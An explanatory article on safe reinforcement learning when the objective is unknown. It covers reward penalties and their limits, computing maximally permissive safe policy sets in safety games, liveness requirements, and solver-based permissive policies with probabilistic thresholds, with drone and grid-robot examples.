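# Safe reinforcement learning by restricting policies to a provably safe set when the objective is unknown

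## Known safety rules and an objective learned by acting

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting and receiving a number, the reward, after each action. The agent isn't told the right actions, so it has to find out by trial and error which actions earn high rewards. In many tasks, however, there are actions it must never try, and safe reinforcement learning is the subfield that deals with these tasks. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe its goal as maximising performance while satisfying safety constraints during both training and deployment. Training is the harder part, because a real car can't crash ten thousand times while learning to drive well, as a simulated car can.

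Engineers often know a task's safety requirements well before they know its objective. They know how a robot moves and what it must not hit, but what its users want may become clear only once it is running. One family of methods uses a model of the environment and a list of forbidden outcomes to compute in advance which ways of behaving are safe. The agent then learns by trial and error among those alone. How useful this is depends on what the computation assumes and how much reward the agent loses by staying within the safe set.

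### States, actions, policies and Q-learning

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, and for each state $s$ and action $a$ the probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ that the next state is $s'$. A state must contain all the information relevant to predicting the future, so for a robot crossing a room where a janitor is walking around, it includes both the robot's position and the janitor's. A reward function $r(s,a)$ assigns a number to each action in each state. Some works use a cost instead, which is a reward with the sign reversed.

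A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The usual measure of a whole run is the discounted return, $\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 10, or 9 if the rewards start one step later. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return.

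If the rewards and the transition probabilities are all known, finding that policy is a matter of computation, with nothing to learn. Q-learning is a simple method for an agent that knows neither. It keeps a table with an entry $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action: the estimated return from taking $a$ in $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. When the agent takes $a$ in $s$, receives $r$ and lands in $s'$, it changes that one entry:

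$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the new estimate from this step and the previous value in the table, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets what fraction of that difference to add to the previous value.

An agent that always took the action with the highest entry could miss better ones it had never tried, so it has to explore. The standard method, ε-greedy, takes a random action with some small probability ε and the best-looking action otherwise. For a finite MDP, the table converges to the true optimal values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rates shrink at a suitable pace. The course notes *Q-Learning* impose the Robbins–Monro condition on these rates, which requires the rates for each entry to sum to infinity while their squares have a finite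 sum. Trying every action in every state includes steering into the wall, so the convergence proof depends on behaviour that a safety engineer wants to forbid.

### Bad states, thresholds, and two kinds of requirement

Safety enters the model as a set $T$ of bad states, for instance all those in which the robot and the janitor stand on the same tile. Once the policy is fixed, only chance remains, and the probability $p_s$ of ever reaching $T$ from state $s$ is a definite number. It equals 1 for states in $T$. Elsewhere it is an average over what may happen next:

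$$p_s = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\, p_{s'}$$

If there are several solutions, the smallest non-negative one is correct. The safety threshold $\lambda$ is the highest value of this probability that the designer accepts at the start of a run. A threshold of zero means the event must never happen. The janitor example comes from *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015), which sets $\lambda$ to 0.1.

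The threshold applies to the whole run. An agent that takes a one-in-a-thousand risk of failure at each step has a 63% chance of failing within a thousand steps, and is certain to fail eventually if it continues forever.

The calculation also identifies states that look harmless but make harm unavoidable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) gives the example of a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but is going too fast to stop, and calls such a state irrecoverable. A rule that only forbids entering a bad state on the next step would not prevent the collision, because the mistake came several steps earlier. The reach probability in an irrecoverable state is 1 whatever the driver does, so a method that computes it can avoid entering that state.

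*Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (Wen, Ehlers and Topcu, 2015) uses the standard division of requirements into safety and liveness properties. A safety property, such as "never collide", requires that something bad never happens. Any run that violates it does so at some finite point, and nothing the agent does afterward can undo the violation. A liveness property, such as "visit the upper left corner infinitely often", requires that something good eventually happens, or happens again and again. Any finite beginning can still be continued in a way that satisfies it, so an agent can put off the visit for a million steps without violating the requirement. Liveness properties are therefore awkward for methods that work by forbidding actions, since no single step causes the violation.

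### What is unknown, and what is not

The safety rules are known beforehand, but the objective is unknown: the agent learns its reward or cost only by taking actions. Two cases from 2015 illustrate this.

Wen and colleagues study controllers that serve a human operator. The designers of an autonomous vehicle can write down the fixed rules, such as keeping to the correct lane, never jumping a red light and eventually reaching the destination. The operator has further preferences that nobody considered at design time, and the controller learns about these only through rewards. In their simplest example, two robots take turns moving on a square grid, and the controlled robot must never collide with the other. It receives a reward of 1 whenever its move leaves it diagonal to the other robot and 0 otherwise. It isn't told this rule and has to infer what its operator likes from the reward after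 each move. Their model is a game that assigns no probabilities to the other robot's moves, so the safety rules have to hold whatever the other robot does.

In the example from Junges and colleagues, a robot has to reach the opposite corner of a room while avoiding a janitor who moves at random. Each move burns fuel at a rate that depends on the surface, and the robot learns that rate only by driving on the surface. The method does require a lower and an upper bound, given in advance, on the fuel each action uses.

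Both works assume that the dynamics relevant to safety are known. Wen and colleagues give the controller the full game, with every possible move and its result. Junges and colleagues give it the transition probabilities of the robot and the janitor. This is much more information than ordinary reinforcement learning requires, and the safety guarantees depend on it. If the janitor moves differently from the model, the computed probability of a collision is wrong.

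The dynamics and the objective also cannot always be separated. Suppose that running out of fuel in the middle of the room counts as a bad state. The state must then include the fuel level, and the transition probabilities depend on how much fuel the robot uses on each surface. The robot was going to learn these amounts by driving, but now it needs to know them before it sets off. The separation holds only where the unknown numbers do not affect whether the robot can reach a bad state.

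### Why a penalty in the reward does not solve the problem

A much simpler way to discourage failure is to subtract a penalty from the reward when failure happens. This needs no model, and practitioners do it all the time, but it is hard to choose how large the penalty should be.

Suppose an agent can take an ordinary road that never fails or a shortcut that earns 10 more reward but ends in a bad state with probability 0.05. With a penalty of $C$ for failure, the shortcut is better on average by $10 - 0.05\,C$, which is positive for every $C$ below 200. If the designer chose a penalty of 100, the agent would take the shortcut, and that would be the correct choice under its reward. In general, deterring the agent from a shortcut that earns $g$ more and fails with probability $p$ requires a penalty above $g/p$. But $g$ depends on the objective, which nobody knows yet. If the shortcut turns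 out to be worth 50 more than the road to the operator, the penalty has to exceed 1,000.

A penalty can also be too large. If the designer's threshold is 0.1, the shortcut is permitted, but a penalty of 1,000 makes the agent refuse it and lose 10 needlessly. How often the agent fails under a given penalty depends on the rewards, whereas a threshold caps the probability of failure.

What about an enormous penalty, when the threshold is zero? In theory this can work. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove that for bounded rewards and deterministic dynamics, under mild assumptions, some finite penalty always makes the optimal policy both safe and optimal for the original task, and that any larger penalty does too. They add that the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute. Thomas and colleagues give an explicit sufficient value for a deterministic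 setting in which the agent, once it has failed, receives $-C$ at every step for ever:

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

Here $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest rewards, and $H$ is the maximum number of steps between entering an irrecoverable state and failing. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 10$, the penalty must exceed about 0.11 per step. With $H = 100$ it must exceed 1.73. If rewards range from 0 to 100 instead, both thresholds are a hundred times larger. The designer therefore needs to know the range of the rewards, but not their exact values.

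Randomness raises the penalty needed to discourage failure. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) study tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal or a bad state, and look for the penalty at which the optimal policy makes failure as unlikely as possible. Their penalty grows with the range of the rewards and the longest expected time to the end of the task, and is divided by a measure of how much the agent's choices affect whether it fails. That measure is 1 in a deterministic task and falls towards 0 as the outcome depends more on chance, so the penalty grows without limit. Calculating the penalty exactly would require the failure probability of every policy from every state.

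Very large penalties also make learning worse, regardless of how they affect the optimum. In a small grid world with a lava tile, Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that large penalties slowed convergence, while small ones led the agent to fall into the lava more often. *CSPO* (2026) lists noisier gradients and overly conservative behaviour among the effects of large coefficients. *FAITH* (2026) attributes part of the problem to optimising safety and performance together, because a step that improves safety can undo progress on the task.

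A recent experiment shows the effects of setting a penalty too low or too high. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) trained a simulated vehicle to follow a winding path that swings 2.5 metres to each side. The lane ends at 1.8 metres, so maximising the tracking reward means leaving it. With a low penalty, the vehicle stayed safe in 1.8% of episodes. With a high penalty, it stayed safe in all of them, but its typical sideways tracking error was 1.11 metres. Their own method replaces each unsafe action with the nearest one that keeps a safe retreat available. It was also safe in every episode, with an error of 0.53 metres. They tried only two penalty settings, and a value in between might have done better, but finding it would have taken more training runs, with more departures from the lane. Massiani and colleagues also cite a benchmark in which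 penalties outperformed a well-known algorithm for constrained optimisation.

However well the penalty is tuned, the agent learns about it only by failing. In the two-route example, suppose the ordinary road gives a reward of 0, the penalty is 1,000, which is ample, and the agent uses Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.1. Until the first failure, the shortcut appears to gain 10, so the agent keeps taking it and first fails, on average, on the twentieth try. That failure lowers the shortcut's estimated value from about 10 to −90, and the agent switches to the ordinary road. But it still explores. If it picks a route at random one time in ten, it takes the shortcut on 5% of its trips and fails on one trip in 400. Each exploratory trip on the shortcut that doesn't fail raises the estimate again. After 22 such trips in a row, which happens about a third of the time, the estimate is above 0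 and the agent returns to the shortcut until it next fails.

This isn't limited to toy examples. Thomas and colleagues observe that learners without a model typically have to commit some violations before they can avoid them. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly criticizes most existing penalty methods for reacting only after a violation. Nangue Tasse and colleagues' algorithm estimates the penalty during learning and, in random environments, raises it each time the agent enters a bad state. Entering bad states to learn the penalty is acceptable in a simulator, but not when a robot shares a room with a janitor.

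Researchers have developed three main ways to keep an agent safe while it learns its objective by acting. The first restricts the agent, before learning starts, to policies that a calculation on the model has shown to be safe. The second checks each action during learning with a shield, a component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions. The third includes safety in the optimisation as a bound on expected cost, which turns the problem into a constrained MDP and lets the algorithm adjust the penalty for failure as it learns.

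## Rules that must never be broken: computing the largest safe set

With a safety threshold of zero, a program can compute every safe policy before the agent acts, without knowing the transition probabilities. If the agent's policy and the environment's possible moves could lead to a bad state in, say, five steps, the probability of failure is above zero. An agent that must never fail therefore has to prepare for every possible event, as if it were playing a two-player game against an opponent who always picks the worst one.

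### Agent against environment

The game has a finite set of states $S$. The agent moves in some states and the environment moves in the others, where the environment stands for everything the agent doesn't control, such as other robots, people, weather and luck. Each move leads to one known next state. The agent loses if it ever enters the set $T$ of bad states and wins otherwise. Computer scientists call this a safety game. A policy is safe if it wins whatever the environment does.

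The model only has to list which moves are possible. If the janitor from the earlier example turns left twice as often as the designers thought, the set of safe policies stays the same, because turning left was already on the list. But if the janitor can also walk diagonally and the designers left that out, the robot may have a collision that the calculation had ruled out.

### Dropping states until nothing changes

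The calculation starts from all the states that are not bad and repeatedly drops those where the agent can't be sure of staying inside. Write $W_i$ for the states left after round $i$:

$$W_0 = S \setminus T$$

$$W_{i+1} = \{ s \in W_i : \text{agent's turn, and some action leads into } W_i \} \;\cup\; \{ s \in W_i : \text{environment's turn, and every move leads into } W_i \}$$

The agent needs only one good action, because it can choose that action. It can't choose the environment's move, so all of those have to be harmless. Once a round drops nothing, further rounds would drop nothing either, and the remaining set $W$ is a fixed point of the operation. In each state of $W$ where it is the agent's turn, the agent may take exactly the actions that keep it inside:

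$$\text{Allowed}(s) = \{ a : \text{next}(s,a) \in W \}$$

Suppose a drone carries parcels between a launch pad and a roof. On the ground, it can stay where it is, fly low or fly high. After takeoff, the wind determines where it goes. Low flight always ends at the pad or the roof. High flight can end at the roof, but the wind can instead push the drone into a canyon, where it can't land and has to fly out through a narrow gap. In the gap, the wind either carries it through to the pad or smashes it against the rock.

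| State | Whose turn | Possible next states | Dropped in round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pad | drone | pad, low flight, high flight | never |
| Roof | drone | roof, low flight, high flight | never |
| Low flight | wind | pad, roof | never |
| High flight | wind | roof, canyon | 3 |
| Canyon | drone | gap | 2 |
| Gap | wind | pad, crash | 1 |
| Crash | none | crash | bad from the start |

The algorithm removes the gap in round 1 because the wind there can cause a crash. It removes the canyon in round 2 because the only exit is through the gap, and high flight in round 3 because the wind can carry the drone from there into the canyon. It removes nothing in round 4, so the safe set consists of the pad, the roof and low flight. On the ground, the drone may stay put or fly low.

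Flying high is three moves away from a crash, but the wind might never blow towards the canyon in the drone's working life. The calculation still rules out flying high, because a threshold of zero allows no risk of a crash, however small, no matter how much time the high route would save.

### Why every mixture is safe and no safe policy is missing

Suppose the agent starts in $W$ and always takes an allowed action. Its own moves keep it in $W$ by definition. The environment's moves do too, because the program removed every environment state with a move that leaves $W$. So the run stays in $W$ forever and never reaches a bad state, because $W$ contains none.

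This argument holds however the agent picks among the allowed actions, whether it picks at random, follows a half-trained Q-table, or switches between two policies mid-run. The agent can't get stuck, because each of its states in $W$ has at least one allowed action. Inside $W$ it can try every allowed action as often as Q-learning needs to converge. An engineer can also use the same list of allowed actions as a shield for an already trained policy.

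The restriction is maximally permissive, meaning it excludes no safe policy. From a state that the program dropped in round 1, either the environment can move to a bad state or the agent must. From a state dropped in round 2, either the environment can move to a state dropped in round 1 or the agent must, and so on. The environment can therefore force a bad state within n moves from any state dropped in round n. A policy that takes a forbidden action in a state it can reach gives the environment this opportunity, so every safe policy takes only allowed actions in the states it can reach.

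For a safety game, the maximally permissive policy is unique and needs no memory of earlier moves, a result that *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) credits to work from 1995. The calculation finishes after at most as many rounds as there are states, as *The Theory of Universal Graphs for Infinite Duration Games* (2021) notes. A program can avoid scanning the whole graph in each round by keeping a count, for each of the agent's states, of the actions that still lead into the set. Whenever it removes a state, it lowers the counts of the agent's states with moves to that state and removes those whose count reaches zero. It also removes any environment state with a move to the removed state. Since the program handles each move once, its running time is proportional to the number of moves in the graph, as *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023) states.

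Control engineers had a version of this idea decades before anyone used it for reinforcement learning. *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018) traces it to a 1982 paper by Ramadge and Wonham about systems, such as factories, whose behaviour is a sequence of separate events. A supervisor can prevent some events, such as a machine starting, but not others, such as a machine breaking down. It could satisfy most safety rules by preventing everything it can, so the goal is to find the supervisor that satisfies the rules while preventing as little as possible. Ramadge and Wonham proved that a unique least restrictive solution exists and can be computed in polynomial time.

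Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002), in *Permissive strategies*, brought the idea into the theory of games on graphs. They proposed comparing policies by the set of runs each allows, and gave two practical reasons to prefer a policy that allows more. If a fault makes an action temporarily unavailable, the controller can take another without waiting. And if an engineer later wants to refine the controller, a restrictive policy may already have excluded the behaviour the refinement needs. Learning an unknown objective is a refinement of this kind, which the agent makes after the safety engineer has finished.

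### Learning an unknown reward inside the set

Wen and colleagues put the two parts together in an algorithm with four steps.

1. Compute a permissive policy, and a maximally permissive one if possible.
2. Delete from the game every move of the agent that this policy forbids. If the policy uses memory, make the memory part of the state. Every run of the resulting game satisfies the safety rules, so the learner can ignore them.
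3. Run a reinforcement learning algorithm on the smaller game to find the policy with the highest reward.
4. Translate the learned policy back into the original game.

For the third step they use maximin-Q, a variation of Q-learning for games. Since they treat the environment as an opponent, they judge a policy by the lowest discounted return that the environment could inflict on it, and maximin-Q looks for the policy whose lowest return is highest. For a game in which the two sides take turns, one can write the update as

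$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \Bigl[\, r + \gamma \min_{b}\, \max_{a' \in \text{Allowed}(s_b)} Q(s_b, a') - Q(s,a) \Bigr]$$

where $b$ runs over the environment's possible replies to action $a$ and $s_b$ is the state after reply $b$. Ordinary Q-learning would use the state in which the agent actually landed. Suppose the drone flies low from the pad and earns nothing for it, its best entry at the pad is 4, its best entry at the roof is 10, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If the wind takes it to the roof, Q-learning moves the entry for flying low towards 9. Maximin-Q moves it towards 3.6, since the wind could have taken the drone back to the pad.

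Their Theorem 1 covers safety rules that consist of a condition on the first state and a condition on every step, such as "no step ends in a collision". For these rules, the four steps give a safe policy with the highest worst-case discounted reward of all safe policies, whatever the unknown reward function is. This is because the permissive policy allows every safe policy, so the best one is still in the smaller game, and maximin-Q converges to the best policy in that game.

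The agent is safe from its first move, but it reaches the best policy only in the limit, and the theorem doesn't bound how much reward it loses before then. That policy is also optimal only against the most hostile environment. If the environment is usually less hostile, a different policy in the same set may earn more on average. A designer who cares about the average can use another learning algorithm in the third step without changing the first two, because the safety guarantee doesn't depend on the learning algorithm.

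Wen and colleagues tested the algorithm in 2015 on the two robots that take turns on a grid. The other robot must move to a neighbouring cell on each turn, while the controlled robot may also stay put. All the tests ran on a laptop with 8 GB of memory.

| Grid | States in the smaller game | Time to extract the safe policies | Time to learn | Learning steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 120 | 0.10 s | 4.28 s | 90,000 |
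| 4 × 4 | 432 | 0.21 s | 16.35 s | 320,000 |
| 5 × 5 | 1,120 | 2.20 s | 43.12 s | 850,000 |
| 6 × 6 | 2,400 | 19.40 s | 88.69 s | 1.81 million |
| 8 × 8 | 7,840 | 30.29 s | 305.77 s | 6.05 million |
| 10 × 10 | 19,440 | 300.00 s | 771.73 s | 15.62 million |

The state counts show what the extracted policy forbids. Two robots can stand on different cells of a 3-by-3 grid in 72 ways, and all 72 remain when it is the controlled robot's turn. That leaves 48 of the 120 states for the other robot's turn. The missing 24 are the positions with the robots side by side, in which the other robot could step onto the controlled one. The policy therefore forbids only ending a move next to the other robot, which the controlled robot can always avoid.

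A check on the 4-by-4 grid showed that the learned policy was the best possible there. The controlled robot earns a reward when it is diagonal to the other robot. If it needs $k$ moves without reward to reach such a position, it can earn at most $0.9^k/(1-0.9)$, which is 10, 9, 8.1 or 7.29 for $k$ from 0 to 3. The learned values converged to exactly these four maximums.

From the smallest grid to the largest, the number of states grew 162-fold and the learning time about 180-fold. The extraction time grew 3,000-fold, although in theory it should grow only in proportion to the number of states. Outside a simulator, the number of learning steps would be a bigger obstacle. A real robot that made one move per second would need half a year to make 15.62 million moves. If the model is right, the robot wouldn't collide with anything in that time, but it would spend most of it behaving worse than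 it could.

### Requirements that something good must happen

All of this works for safety properties, but liveness properties are much harder. Wen and colleagues show why with a game that has two states and no opponent. In the first state, the agent can stay or leave, and either action earns 10. Leaving takes it to the second state, where it remains forever and earns nothing. The only requirement is that the agent eventually reaches the second state.

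With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that stays $n$ times and then leaves earns $100\,(1 - 0.9^{\,n+1})$. That is 10 if it leaves at once, 68.6 after ten stays and 99.5 after fifty. Staying for ever would earn the full 100, but it violates the requirement. A policy with finite memory can count only up to some number of stays before it leaves, and a policy that counts one further earns more, so no finite-memory policy is optimal. Wen and colleagues conclude that an optimal policy would need infinite memory. But even infinite memory wouldn't be enough here, because every run that satisfies the requirement leaves after a finite number of stays and earns less than 100.

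The same game has no maximally permissive policy. Such a policy would have to include "stay n times, then leave" for every finite n, so it would have to allow staying after any number of earlier stays. But then it would also allow the agent to stay forever, which is not acceptable even though each separate policy is fine. The problem arises because the agent can choose again at every step, the same freedom that made the safe set convenient for a learner.

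Bernet and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Suppose an infinite run fails the agent's requirement even though the agent could still have met it from every state along the way. Then for each finite beginning of the run, some successful policy follows that beginning and later leaves the run. A policy that included all these policies would allow every finite beginning, and therefore the whole failed run. So a maximally permissive policy can exist only if staying in states from which the agent can succeed is enough to meet the requirement, which makes the game a safety game.

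Some requirements that look like liveness pass this test. If the agent in the two-state game could not stay, it would reach the second state in every run, so there would be nothing to enforce. Wen and colleagues cite a method by Ehlers and Finkbeiner for detecting requirements that amount to safety in a given game, though it is very slow in the worst case.

For the rest, Bernet and colleagues pursue a weaker goal. They call a policy permissive if it always meets the requirement and allows every run of every memoryless policy that does. Such policies always exist, and a program can find them with counters. Suppose the agent has to keep returning to a corner, and the game has $n$ states outside it. A successful memoryless policy never visits more than $n$ states in a row outside the corner, because otherwise it would visit one of them twice and could repeat the same loop forever. So the program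 adds a counter that goes up by one at every state outside the corner and returns to zero at the corner, and it treats a count above $n$ as a bad state. This gives a safety game, in which a maximally permissive policy exists. The full construction uses several counters to handle much more complicated requirements. According to *Down the Borel Hierarchy* (2012), which extends the method to another class of games, the resulting policy includes every policy that keeps the counters within their limits, with or without memory.

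A rule that is permissive under this definition can still exclude much higher rewards. In the two-state game, the only successful memoryless policy leaves at once, so a rule that tells the agent to leave at once counts as permissive, although the agent then earns 10 when it could earn almost 100.

Wen and colleagues measured this loss in two experiments. In the first, on the 4-by-4 grid, the controlled robot had to visit two opposite corners repeatedly, as long as the other robot kept visiting the remaining two. The learned rewards were lower than without this requirement because the permissive policy excluded some good policies. The requirement itself should reduce the rewards very little, since the robot can delay its visits.

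The second experiment shows how much counters help. On a 3-by-3 grid, the controlled robot had to keep visiting at least one of two given corners. Wen and colleagues first used a permissive policy without memory, then six versions with a limit on the number of moves since the last visit. The limit makes the requirement stricter than necessary but turns it into a safety property. No policy can earn more than 10 in this game.

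| Permissive policy | Highest learned reward | Learning time |
|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 5.74 | 9.87 s |
| Limit 4 | 8.09 | 9.70 s |
| Limit 6 | 8.87 | 16.00 s |
| Limit 8 | 9.24 | 27.34 s |
| Limit 10 | 9.46 | 41.54 s |
| Limit 14 | 9.70 | 83.88 s |
| Limit 20 | 9.86 | 275.88 s |

The tightest limit recovers more than half of the missing reward without taking any more time. After that the gains shrink quickly. Raising the limit from 14 to 20 adds 0.16 to the reward and more than triples the learning time. Learning slows because the counter is part of the state, so the agent has to learn a separate value for each count. The designer has to choose the limit before anyone knows the reward, so they can't tell whether 6 is enough or 20 is too few.

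*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) avoids a fixed limit by changing the probabilities of actions over time. Its method shields a policy that has already been trained. It uses the graph of the game to compute groups of actions. If an agent keeps passing through certain states, it must also keep taking an action from the corresponding group. A counter records how often the agent has passed up the chance since it last took one. The shield multiplies this count by a small number, the enforcement parameter, adds the result to the probability of each action in the group, and rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. It also removes any action whose probability has fallen below a cut-off, so the agent can't keep avoiding the group for ever.

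In the two-state game, suppose the trained policy leaves with probability 0.001 on each move and the enforcement parameter is 0.00001. After 50 stays, the probability of leaving is still only about 0.0015, and by then less than 1% of the discounted reward remains to be earned. After 100,000 stays, the probability of leaving is about one half. Anand and colleagues prove that this works whenever the agent can meet the requirement from every state. For any $\varepsilon$ above zero, some choice of the parameters then keeps the loss of discounted reward below $\varepsilon$.

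This result relies heavily on discounting, because an agent that discounts future rewards can collect nearly all of its reward first and make its required visits later. Anand and colleagues call that solution trivial in their test environment. When the objective is the average reward per step over an endless run, early steps count no more than late ones. Anand and colleagues must then also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so that it can always go back to earning rewards after a visit.

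The average-reward experiments used 383 random grids between 5 and 13 cells wide, with 100,000 steps on each. The robot followed the best policy for average reward, while the shield made it also visit a given region. A higher enforcement parameter led to more visits and less reward, and the reward fell faster on grids where the region was far from the rewarding cells. For the same reward, the shield produced many more visits than simply making the policy more random. The experiments didn't compare the method with its closest competitors, whose software the researchers couldn't get.

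### What the calculation costs

The time needed to compute the safe set depends on how the designers express the rules. Wen and colleagues use linear temporal logic, a formal language that adds words such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. For the simple rules that Theorem 1 covers, the time is proportional to the number of moves in the game and to the length of the formula. For arbitrary formulas, the worst case is doubly exponential, so the time can grow like $2^{2^n}$ with the formula's length $n$, which exceeds four billion at $n = 5$.

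Even a formula that states a pure safety property, for which a maximally permissive policy certainly exists, can take this much computation, because a rule may refer to the past. To enforce "never enter the laboratory after the workshop without washing first", the program has to track whether the robot has been in the workshop, and a long formula can require it to track an enormous number of histories. Designers can often avoid this by adding the memory to the state themselves. If the state includes a yes-or-no entry for whether the robot needs to wash, the rule becomes a condition on single steps again. For liveness, the software that Wen and colleagues used accepts a restricted class of formulas, roughly of the form "if the environment keeps doing these things, the agent keeps doing those". Both of their liveness experiments use formulas from this class.

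A larger problem in practice is the number of states. Wonham and colleagues give the example of a workcell with ten machines that have five states each, which has about ten million states in total. Each additional moving object multiplies the total, so a third robot on the 10-by-10 grid would make the game around a hundred times larger. An algorithm whose running time is linear in the size of the graph doesn't help much when the graph grows exponentially with the number of machines or moving objects. When positions and speeds vary continuously, there are infinitely many states, and engineers need other ways to describe a safe set.

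The agent must also know which state it is in. In the grid experiments, the controlled robot could always see the other one. With incomplete information, there may be no largest safe set, even for a plain safety rule. Suppose a vehicle can enter either of two tunnels and its supervisor can't tell which one it took. A left turn at the end is safe in the first tunnel but fatal in the second. The supervisor can close the second tunnel and permit the left turn, or open both tunnels and forbid it. Each solution is safe and allows something the other forbids, but combining them would permit the fatal turn. Wonham and colleagues describe stricter conditions on the supervisor that restore a unique largest solution but exclude some safe behaviour.

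## Rules that allow a small chance of failure: sets of safe policies

A threshold of zero kept the drone off its high route even if the wind would almost never blow it into the canyon. In other tasks, a threshold of zero leaves no safe policy, because some chance of failure remains whatever the agent does. A designer can then accept a higher threshold, such as a 10% chance of a collision per run. With a threshold of zero, the model only had to list the possible moves. Now it must also give their probabilities, and the guarantee depends on how accurate they are. The safety game also no longer works, because it is used to check each action separately.

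### Safe choices that add up to an unsafe policy

Junges and colleagues show the problem with an example that has two decisions and a threshold of 0.3. We can retell it as a drone flight, with numbers chosen to fit theirs. At takeoff, the drone picks route a, which leads into a storm with probability 0.6, or route b, which does so with probability 0.4. If it meets the storm, it either flies on (c) and crashes with probability 0.6, or turns back (d) and crashes with probability 0.4. It cannot crash outside the storm.

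| At takeoff | In the storm | Probability of a crash | Within 0.3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | c | 0.36 | no |
| a | d | 0.24 | yes |
| b | c | 0.24 | yes |
| b | d | 0.16 | yes |

Each of the four actions belongs to some safe policy, so a program that allowed every such action would allow all four. The drone could then combine a with c and exceed the threshold.

A stricter rule would allow an action only if the risk from that point on is at most 0.3. But in the storm even turning back carries a risk of 0.4, so this rule leaves the drone with no allowed action there. Yet three of the four policies are safe, because the drone often doesn't meet the storm.

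When the threshold is zero, the two rules agree, which is why the safety game could classify actions one at a time. When it is above zero, all the states share the allowed risk, so whether the drone may choose c depends on how much risk it took at takeoff.

A drone that remembers its route could follow the rule "c only after b", but memory doesn't always help. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there are models in which no shield, even one with memory, is safe and also allows every safe policy.

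Junges and colleagues consider policies without memory. They look for a permissive policy, a set of allowed actions for each state, such that every policy that picks from these sets keeps the chance of failure within the threshold. The drone has two permissive policies to which no more actions can be added. One allows a and b at takeoff but only d in the storm, and the other allows only b at takeoff but both c and d in the storm. Neither contains the other, so a designer who must choose between them before the costs are known may exclude the lowest-cost policy.

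### Why not list all the conflicts?

One could try to describe all the safe policies at once by listing the combinations of choices that break the rule. Junges and colleagues call a combination a conflict set if every policy that makes all the choices in it exceeds the threshold. A conflict set is minimal if dropping any one choice makes a safe policy possible again. The drone has one minimal conflict set, which consists of a and c.

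The list can become far too long. Their proof uses a row of $n$ states with a bad state at the end. In each state, the agent can take a cautious action, which moves it one step towards the bad state with probability 0.5 and otherwise ends the run safely, or a reckless action, which always moves it one step. With $k$ reckless choices, the agent reaches the end with probability $0.5^{\,n-k}$. If the threshold is $0.5^{\,n/2+1}$, then $n/2-1$ reckless choices are just acceptable and $n/2$ are too many. Every selection of $n/2$ states for the reckless action is therefore a minimal conflict set, and the number of such selections is

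$$\binom{n}{n/2} \ge 2^{n/2}$$

For 4 states there are 6 minimal conflict sets, for 20 states there are 184,756, and for 40 states there are about 138 billion.

Junges and colleagues take this as a strong sign that nobody can represent all the safe policies exactly in practice. The lemma is weaker than that, because it covers only the number of entries in one kind of list. In this row of states, the short rule "fewer than $n/2$ reckless choices" describes all the safe deterministic policies. But no general method is known here for finding such a rule, so Junges and colleagues use safe sets that leave out some safe policies.

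### Four constraints for a solver

To find a safe set, Junges and colleagues write down constraints and hand them to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values of true-or-false variables and numbers that satisfy a list of conditions. The variable $y_{s,a}$ is true if the set allows action $a$ in state $s$. The number $p_s$, between 0 and 1, is a bound on the risk of reaching a bad state from $s$. With $s_0$ as the initial state, the constraints are:

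$$p_{s_0} \le \lambda \tag{1}$$

$$\text{for every state } s:\quad y_{s,a} \text{ is true for at least one action } a \tag{2}$$

$$\text{for every bad state } s:\quad p_s = 1 \tag{3}$$

$$\text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a:\quad \text{if } y_{s,a}, \text{ then } p_s \ge \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,p_{s'} \tag{4}$$

Constraint 1 keeps the risk at the start of the run within the threshold. Constraint 2 makes sure the agent always has at least one allowed action, and constraint 3 sets the risk to 1 once the agent has failed. Constraint 4 requires the risk number $p_s$ of a state to be at least the average risk number of the states that may follow. This must hold for every allowed action, so $p_s$ has to be high enough for the riskiest one.

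In the drone example, if the solver allows every action, flying on (c) forces the storm's number to be at least 0.6. Route a then forces the number at takeoff to be at least $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$, which contradicts constraint 1. If the solver forbids c, the storm's number can fall to 0.4 and the number at takeoff to $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$, and all four constraints hold.

This covers every policy in the set because, by constraint 4, no allowed action raises the risk number on average. Suppose the number is 0.24 at takeoff but the drone crashes in 30% of its flights. Each crash ends at a risk number of 1 and no flight ends below 0, so the average at the end would be at least 0.30. The number would have risen on average, which is impossible if the drone takes only allowed actions. As in the safety game, how the drone chooses among them doesn't matter.

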